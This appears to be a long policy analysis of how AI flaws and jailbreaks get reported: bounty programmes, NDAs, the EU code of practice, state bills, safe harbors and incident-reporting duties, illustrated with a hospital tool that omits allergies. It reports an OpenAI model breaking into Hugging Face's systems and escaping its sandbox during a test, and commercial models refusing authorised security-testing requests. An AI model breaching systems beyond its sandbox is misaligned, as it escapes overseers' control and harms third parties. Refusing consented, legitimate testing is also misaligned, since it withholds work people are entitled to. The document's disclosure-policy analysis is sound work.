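Safety flaws also get less public tracking than security flaws, which often receive a CVE number, a public identifier that lets everyone refer to the same fault. OpenAI's policy on assigning these numbers excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and similar problems. A hospital checking whether others had already reported the missing allergies would have no such number to look up.

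OpenAI uses a private programme for the most dangerous jailbreaks. In July 2026, it doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted must sign an NDA. OpenAI has a good reason for secrecy, because a working jailbreak could help someone make a weapon. But depending on its terms, the NDA might also prevent testers from telling the public that the safeguards had failed, even without describing the method.

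OpenAI also hires outside testers through a network whose members it selects from applicants. CyberScoop reports that the company commissions the work and decides who does it, and that some members work as little as five to ten hours a year. The network may find many flaws, but it does not protect people OpenAI has not chosen.

Google's AI bounty defined four categories of prompt attack and accepted reports of three, while complaints about content went elsewhere, according to a June 2026 paper by Longpre, Zhu and colleagues. Meta's safe harbor covered only security research when Longpre and colleagues examined it in 2024.

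| Programme | Who can take part | Does it accept safety flaws? | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public bounty | The public | No, but they can go to a separate email address | Anthropic alone judges good faith |
| Anthropic, 2025 jailbreak bounty | Selected researchers | Universal jailbreaks related to weapons | Narrow subject |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | The public | Some, mainly those involving agents | Excludes general jailbreaks |
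| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Selected applicants | Universal jailbreaks related to biology | Requires an NDA |
| Google, AI bounty | The public | Some prompt attacks | Sends complaints about content elsewhere |

### The EU code of practice

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, and companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk".

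Under that chapter, companies agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to these models after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. There is an exception for models similar to one already shown to be safe. The companies must publish their criteria for selecting evaluators.

They also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results. This combines the two safe harbors from the 2024 proposal, since closing an account would be technical retaliation. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure policy, which cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only in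 exceptional cases, such as when publication would make the risk materially worse. Anthropic's bounty policy has no such time limit.

The code's protection is limited. The company still selects the evaluators, though it must publish its criteria. The chapter covers large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model, so a hospital that found missing allergies would probably not be protected. The code is not a law, and an evaluator probably could not sue a company for breaking the promise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

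### US state bills

State lawmakers have written protections for some AI company employees but not for outside testers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, from the disclose.io project, reviewed ten bills in seven states as they stood on 24 August 2026. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills give large developers duties such as publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents. Several use the phrase "good faith" but apply it only to developers' statements or to employees who report wrongdoing.

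The review focuses mainly on people who use an AI model to test something else, such as a security consultant who asks a chatbot to analyse a client's network. It argues that the bills could make this work harder. If a law lists AI-assisted cyberattacks among the risks a developer must reduce, the developer has another reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, even when the client has agreed to the test.

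The review calls this last step an inference. None of the bills orders developers to block such requests, and most concern disasters that kill or seriously injure dozens of people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Companies were also refusing such requests before the bills existed. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. The safeguards on commercial models blocked Hugging Face's investigators from analyzing the incident, so they switched to a model they could run themselves.

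Connecticut's law comes closest to recognising authorised testing. It defines a cyberattack as access that damages data or a system and is "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization", so a test with the owner's consent is not a cyberattack. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* recommends that other states copy this wording. It also proposes adding a sentence to each bill stating that developers need not restrict good-faith security research on systems the user has permission to test.

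That sentence would do little for someone who tests the AI model itself. The developer would know that the law does not require a refusal, but could still close the tester's account or sue for breach of contract. A real safe harbor would have to limit what the developer may do.

Federal proposals would not require protection for people who report AI flaws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, has no provision for security research and would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommended in a January 2025 draft that developers adopt a safe harbor for outside safety researchers. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST had not issued a final version by late August 2026.

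### Where a report can go

Even a researcher with legal protection has to find someone who will take the report. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know what reporting options existed, including the ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. Even fewer knew about the bodies that coordinate reports of software flaws, such as CERT/CC.

Of the 12 reporting systems the researchers compared, 3 accepted anonymous reports, 9 allowed public disclosure and 8 coordinated with other organisations. Only Anthropic's HackerOne form and CERT/CC did all three, and Anthropic's entry may be out of date now that it has merged its programmes. The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' systems probably have the same flaw.

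Longpre, Zhu and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to send one report to many places. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, nine of them from AI developers, and asked security researchers to try early versions by reporting real flaws they had found. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted the exact model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was. The final form has up to 30 fields, 6 of them required.

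Suppose a researcher has used invented records to show that a summary tool omits allergies. The form's first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The researcher answers no to all three, so the form skips its questions about attackers. If the flaw did involve child sexual abuse material, the form would direct the researcher to the proper authorities and end there, because even possessing such material can be a crime. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave guidance on what to do in that case.

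The researcher then names the product and describes the fault. FLARE-AI shows which company policies the flaw may breach and suggests recipients, such as the developer, security agencies and public databases of AI failures. The software sends a copy to each recipient the researcher chooses, in a format that computers can sort. The researcher can also download the report and send it privately. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports, which makes it a less attractive target for anyone looking for unfixed flaws.

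FLARE-AI is a channel for reports and gives reporters no legal immunity. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues write that safe harbors remain essential. Sending a report to several recipients could add to the reporter's legal risk. A hospital whose contract makes performance information confidential might breach that contract by sending a report to a public database. Anthropic's policy bars people who report a security flaw from revealing it to third parties before getting written confirmation, so a researcher who sent the report to everyone at once could lose the policy's protection. An option to notify the developer first and the others later would reduce this problem.

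There is no evidence yet on whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. It also does not file the official incident reports that regulators such as the EU's AI Office require. In California, SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to run a separate channel, which the public can use to report critical safety incidents, but the missing allergies would almost certainly fall outside that category.

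### Would safe harbors protect bad actors?

The promise not to sue would give little protection to criminals posing as researchers, a risk developers may worry about. To benefit from it, a criminal would have to show that they had reported the flaw, harmed nobody and followed the other rules, and prosecutors could still bring charges. Longpre and colleagues add that people who mean harm can already ignore the terms of service, while careful researchers stay away from the weaknesses those people exploit.

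The objection is stronger for accounts that a company exempts from its filters, because whoever controls one can obtain dangerous answers before anyone reviews the request. NIST's draft acknowledges that security research can be hard to tell from misuse without more context. Vetting and traceable keys reduce the danger, but somebody could steal a key.

Most tests don't need such an exemption. Counting missing allergies would not normally trigger a filter, and many jailbreak tests check whether the filters work. A company could promise not to close accounts for ordinary research, and require vetting only for people who want the safeguards removed or whose tests involve topics like biological weapons.

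### The cost of sorting reports

Inviting anyone to report flaws brings in many worthless reports, as has happened on the US government's shared platform, and AI tools have made it easier to produce a report that looks convincing. Anthropic now requires a working demonstration of each flaw, and may close false or purely theoretical reports that came from a scanner or an AI system. With FLARE-AI, one bad report might burden many organisations, though the standard format should help them discard it quickly.

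Companies need to match their filters to the kind of flaw being reported. OpenAI's rule that a hijacking attack must work at least half the time is reasonable for that kind of flaw. If a company applied the same rule to errors in medical summaries, it would reject a report that 40 of 1,000 summaries omitted an allergy, even though one such omission could kill someone.

Cost is a better argument against paying for every report than against legal protection. A company can promise not to sue researchers without offering to pay them or reply in detail.

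### Promises that a company can withdraw

Companies can change or withdraw voluntary promises. Anthropic, for example, can change its policy at any time by publishing a new one. Flaws that someone has already reported stay under the policy in force when they were reported. But a researcher halfway through a six-month study may not have reported anything yet, and the rules could change before the study is finished.

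Once a company has switched on HackerOne's AI clause, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off, according to HackerOne's guide. The company can still leave the scheme, but new tests would then not be protected.

A researcher who had relied on a company's promise could ask a court to enforce it, but would need the money to do so. Legislation like Belgium's would be more durable than a promise, which a company can withdraw by editing a web page.

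## Would the remedies that worked elsewhere work for AI?

Some of these remedies would help some of the people who report AI flaws. A ban on gag clauses would give hospitals the right to warn each other about AI products. But AI developers do not depend on a government certificate as health-record vendors do, so the ban would need another means of enforcement. The ban would help outside researchers less, because a developer can close the accounts they use for testing. Laws that make developers report serious incidents can reveal harm that no outsider could see, but they usually apply only after the harm has happened.

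### What AI developers need from government

Certification gives health-record vendors a strong reason to obey the ban on gag clauses. AI developers can sell to most US customers without certification, so lawmakers would have to attach a similar condition to something else that developers want.

Government purchasing is the simplest candidate. A federal agency could refuse to buy from any developer whose standard contracts stop customers from describing faults. The condition would have to cover contracts with all the developer's customers, because changing only the agency's own contract would protect only the agency. A developer that earned little from government contracts might give them up rather than change its terms.

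The EU has more leverage, because some AI systems need an outside assessment before they can be sold there. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, published on EUR-Lex, makes the European Commission responsible for these assessments when the AI Office supervises the system. EU legislators could add a ban on gag clauses to the requirements. But few systems need an outside assessment. Among the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, only biometric systems currently need one, although AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, may need one too. The EU has also delayed the requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

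California may soon have some leverage of its own over AI developers. SB 53 does not require a licence, but in November 2026 the state published recommendations for binding safety standards and independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Two recent state laws set up a framework for organisations that verify AI safety and a register of AI auditors. One of the new standards could require developers to let customers and verifiers report faults, but the governor's announcement does not mention this, and the recommendations are not yet law. The FRONTIER Act, if Congress passed it, might also stop California from adding new duties.

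A dispute over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 suggests that government pressure can change disclosure terms. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that the US government cut off access to the model within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak that helped with cyberattacks. When the restrictions ended in July 2026, Anthropic said it would open a programme for reporting such jailbreaks (Quartz, 2026). The programme requires no NDA. Researchers can publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and they can tell other affected developers.

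Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons still requires an NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, two AI safety researchers who have reported jailbreaks, think outside pressure explains the difference better than the size of the risk does. This is only one case, though, and the government was worried about misuse of the model, not researchers' silence.

### What happens to the tester's access

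If a law voided every gag clause, AI researchers could publish the results they already had, but a developer could still close a researcher's account the same day. The researcher could then no longer test the model, check whether the developer's fix worked, or find out whether the fault came back in the next version. Hospitals don't have this problem when they criticise their record software, because they keep the software and their staff go on seeing its faults.

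Hospitals gained a legal right to publish screenshots of their software and kept the software, but they do not seem to have published more screenshots. AI researchers who fear losing their accounts have an extra reason for caution, so a ban on gag clauses would probably achieve less for them unless it also protected their accounts. The EU's code of practice includes such protection for a small group of evaluators.

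A developer can also limit what evaluators see. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Mission Local reports that the groups could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how well its safeguards and its response had worked. The groups published a report, but voiding a gag clause would not have helped them describe evidence they had agreed not to look for.

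### Flaws that appear only some of the time

Many flaws in ordinary software appear every time someone repeats the same steps, so an engineer can confirm one with a single attempt. AI flaws often appear only some of the time. Suppose the hospital's summary tool has a 4% chance of omitting the allergy each time it summarizes the record of a patient who has one. A developer who checks 20 such summaries has a 44% chance of finding nothing wrong (0.96 multiplied by itself 20 times) and might reject a valid report. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one omission, the developer would have to check 74 summaries. This is why Longpre and Appel want flaw reports to state how often the bad output appears.

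Checking reports this way takes time and money. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute support public disclosure programmes for AI safeguards but warn that sorting the reports could be a significant burden, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

It is also hard to say when a statistical flaw is fixed. A security patch usually closes the hole, but a change to an AI model might only reduce the rate of omissions from 4% to 1%. To be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below 0.4%, a tester would have to check about 750 summaries and find no omissions. If a researcher has to stay silent "until the flaw is fixed", the developer could argue for years that work is continuing. Setting a publication date in advance avoids this argument, and the report can give the error rate on that date.

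How much time developers need to fix flaws is disputed. Google has said that disclosure programmes do not suit jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Both could be right about different flaws, since a developer may be able to filter out a known attack quickly but need much longer to correct a model's general behaviour.

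Deadlines for ordinary software are getting shorter. Anthropic uses AI to find flaws in other organisations' software and has normally given them 90 days before sharing details. From 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for others, or sooner if a patch comes out. Those making progress on a fix can get 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. By contrast, Anthropic's policy for reports about its own systems sets no deadline for letting the researcher publish.

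### Flaws that several developers share

It is hard to set a single deadline for disclosing a flaw that several companies' models share. If a jailbreak works on three companies' models and the first company to fix it publishes the details, attackers can use it against the other two. If everyone waits for the slowest company, that company decides when the details are published.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent body that would notify all affected developers and the relevant government agencies of a flaw at the same time, and give the developers a limited period to fix it. Longpre and Appel want a similar coordination center. Such a body would work only if it could publish the flaw when the time ran out, even if one developer objected.

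Current bounty contracts may prevent this kind of coordination. Anthropic's weapons-related programme forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after the jailbreaks are fixed, and the NDA for OpenAI's programme covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether a participant could warn a second developer. The first developer might not warn the second either, and Longpre and colleagues suggest that competition gives it a reason not to.

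A fix can also take a long time to reach the product. Willis (2025), of Google's Project Zero, describes an "upstream patch gap" in conventional software, where one company has a fix that the companies building on its software have not yet included. The same could happen with the allergy summaries if a small firm kept using an old version of a large developer's model. The hospital might not know where to send its report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features (2025)* examined 264 AI vendors and found that only 64% had a disclosure channel and 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities.

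### When to withhold details

The case for secrecy is strongest for jailbreaks that could help someone build a weapon. Exploiting a software flaw may take a lot of skill, but a jailbreak can be text that anyone can paste into a chatbot. The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and nobody can recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the militant group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and explosives.

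Even an announcement without details could help such people, because they would learn which product to attack and that a search is likely to succeed. A skilled attacker might work out the method from a general description. Keeping everything secret can seem reasonable when the possible result is a mass-casualty weapon.

These are good reasons to withhold the prompt, and sometimes to delay any announcement for a short time. They are much weaker reasons to hide the flaw's existence permanently. Attackers already know that jailbreaks exist, and research by one of the two found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Customers and governments may not know that a particular safeguard has failed, and they need to know to decide how much to rely on it.

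Since July 2025, Google's Project Zero has tried announcing flaws without giving the technical details. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the name of the company, the product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline expires. For example, *Reporting Transparency* lists a flaw in Apple's macOS frameworks reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

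Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) raises the objection that people may panic needlessly if they do not know how serious a flaw is. An announcement of an AI flaw could include a severity rating. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a severity scale for jailbreaks, based on how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how widely they work, and how easy they are to find and turn into a weapon.

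Barton-Cooper's experience shows that a researcher can reveal a problem without revealing the method. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the maker of Grok, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The August 2026 article describes this exchange but not how the jailbreak works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs that keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Researchers could also notify governments and other affected developers.

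Reports of the missing allergies don't need such a delay. An attacker gains little from knowing about the flaw, while each week of silence puts more patients at risk. The hospital should tell the developer immediately, and it has good reason to warn other hospitals the same day, without patients' details. A single waiting period for all AI flaws would therefore be a mistake.

### What compulsory incident reporting can replace

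A duty to report incidents can replace outside reports when only the developer knows about all the incidents. Twenty hospitals might each complain to the developer about an allergic reaction in one of their own patients, without knowing about the other 19. If the developer must tell a regulator, the information can get out even if every hospital and employee is afraid to speak.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act creates such a duty for providers of high-risk AI systems. They must report a serious incident as soon as they establish that their system caused it or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A serious incident includes death or serious harm to health that the system causes "directly or indirectly", according to DLA Piper (2025).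 This wording could cover harm to a patient whose doctor prescribes the wrong drug after reading a faulty AI summary. Hunton reports that the Commission's draft guidance lists misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible malfunctions, so a statistical flaw can qualify if it causes serious harm.

Article 73 would still not cover much of the allergy problem. It does not require a report of 40 faulty summaries if doctors catch every omission before a patient is hurt. If the tool counts as a medical device, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, and leaves injuries to the separate rules on devices. If the tool is not high-risk, the article does not apply. Its official start date was 2 August 2026, but it will probably have little effect before December 2027 because the rules that define high-risk systems were delayed.

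Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Steptoe notes that the 2026 amendment did not delay the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission has told these developers that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That may make companies less afraid to report, but it does not help them find incidents they have not noticed.

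The attack on Hugging Face showed the limits of California's SB 53, which gives frontier developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, such as those that cause physical injury or death. A state official told a hearing in August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and was the first to tell the public about it, days before OpenAI disclosed its role.

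The California governor's November recommendations would expand the duty to report incidents, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious ones. But reports under SB 53 go to the state's emergency office, and the Legislature exempted them from public records requests, so a hospital deciding whether to buy an AI product might never see the reports about it.

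A developer may also have reasons not to look closely for incidents. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that companies may avoid documenting risks because the records could help someone sue them. A dated report from an outsider makes it harder for a company to claim later that it did not know of the problem.

Outsiders also help check whether companies obey the reporting laws. The FDA can estimate how many drug trials lack results because researchers register trials before they begin. Nobody can register an AI incident in advance, so a regulator cannot count the missing reports the same way. In February 2026, in an early allegation under SB 53, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released a coding model. OpenAI disputed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

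### The missing allergy under each remedy

If a separate AI company sells the hospital its summary tool, the existing ban on gag clauses in health-record contracts does not apply. A new law voiding gag clauses in AI contracts would help the hospital most, by letting it publish the figure of 40 in 1,000 without the company's permission. Whether the law also helped employees and contracted evaluators would depend on its wording. If it copied the health-record rule, vendors could still stop their own staff and contractors from speaking publicly.

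A safe harbor for testing would help an outside researcher who tests the tool with invented records more than it would help the hospital. It would have to cover faults other than security flaws and protect the researcher's account. The hospital already has evidence from its own patients, so permission to test would add little. The safe harbor also might not release the hospital from a promise of confidentiality.

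Whistleblower law is the main protection for an employee who has seen the internal test results. In New York or Illinois, the employee could report a substantial danger to patients' health, but SB 53's protection for warnings about catastrophic risk would not apply. Late amendments narrowed eligibility under SB 53, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Mandatory incident reporting could help employees indirectly. If the company hid an injury that it had to report, it would be breaking the law, and whistleblower statutes protect reports of violations more widely than warnings about lawful dangers.

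A copyright exemption would help almost nobody here, because counting missing allergies does not require breaking a digital lock. It might help if the tool ran on a device with encrypted software and a researcher needed to find out why it dropped the allergies.

The table shows how each remedy would affect the five people who might report the flaw.

| Who holds the report | Voided gag clause | Safe harbor | Whistleblower law | Copyright exemption | Compulsory incident reporting |
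|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside researcher | Can publish, but may lose the account | Helps most, if it covers accounts and all flaws | No help | Helps only if there is a real lock | No protection |
| Business customer | Helps most | Helps only with extra tests | Usually no help | Little help | May alert a regulator after serious harm |
| Ordinary user | Can post the error; US law on reviews may already allow this | Helps only with deliberate tests | No help | No help | May alert a regulator after serious harm |
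| Employee | Helps only if the law covers staff | No help | Helps most, if the danger or violation qualifies | No help | Makes hiding a reportable injury a violation |
| Contracted evaluator | Helps if the law covers evaluators | Little help, since the developer already permits the tests | Helps in some places, including the EU and New York | Little help | No protection |
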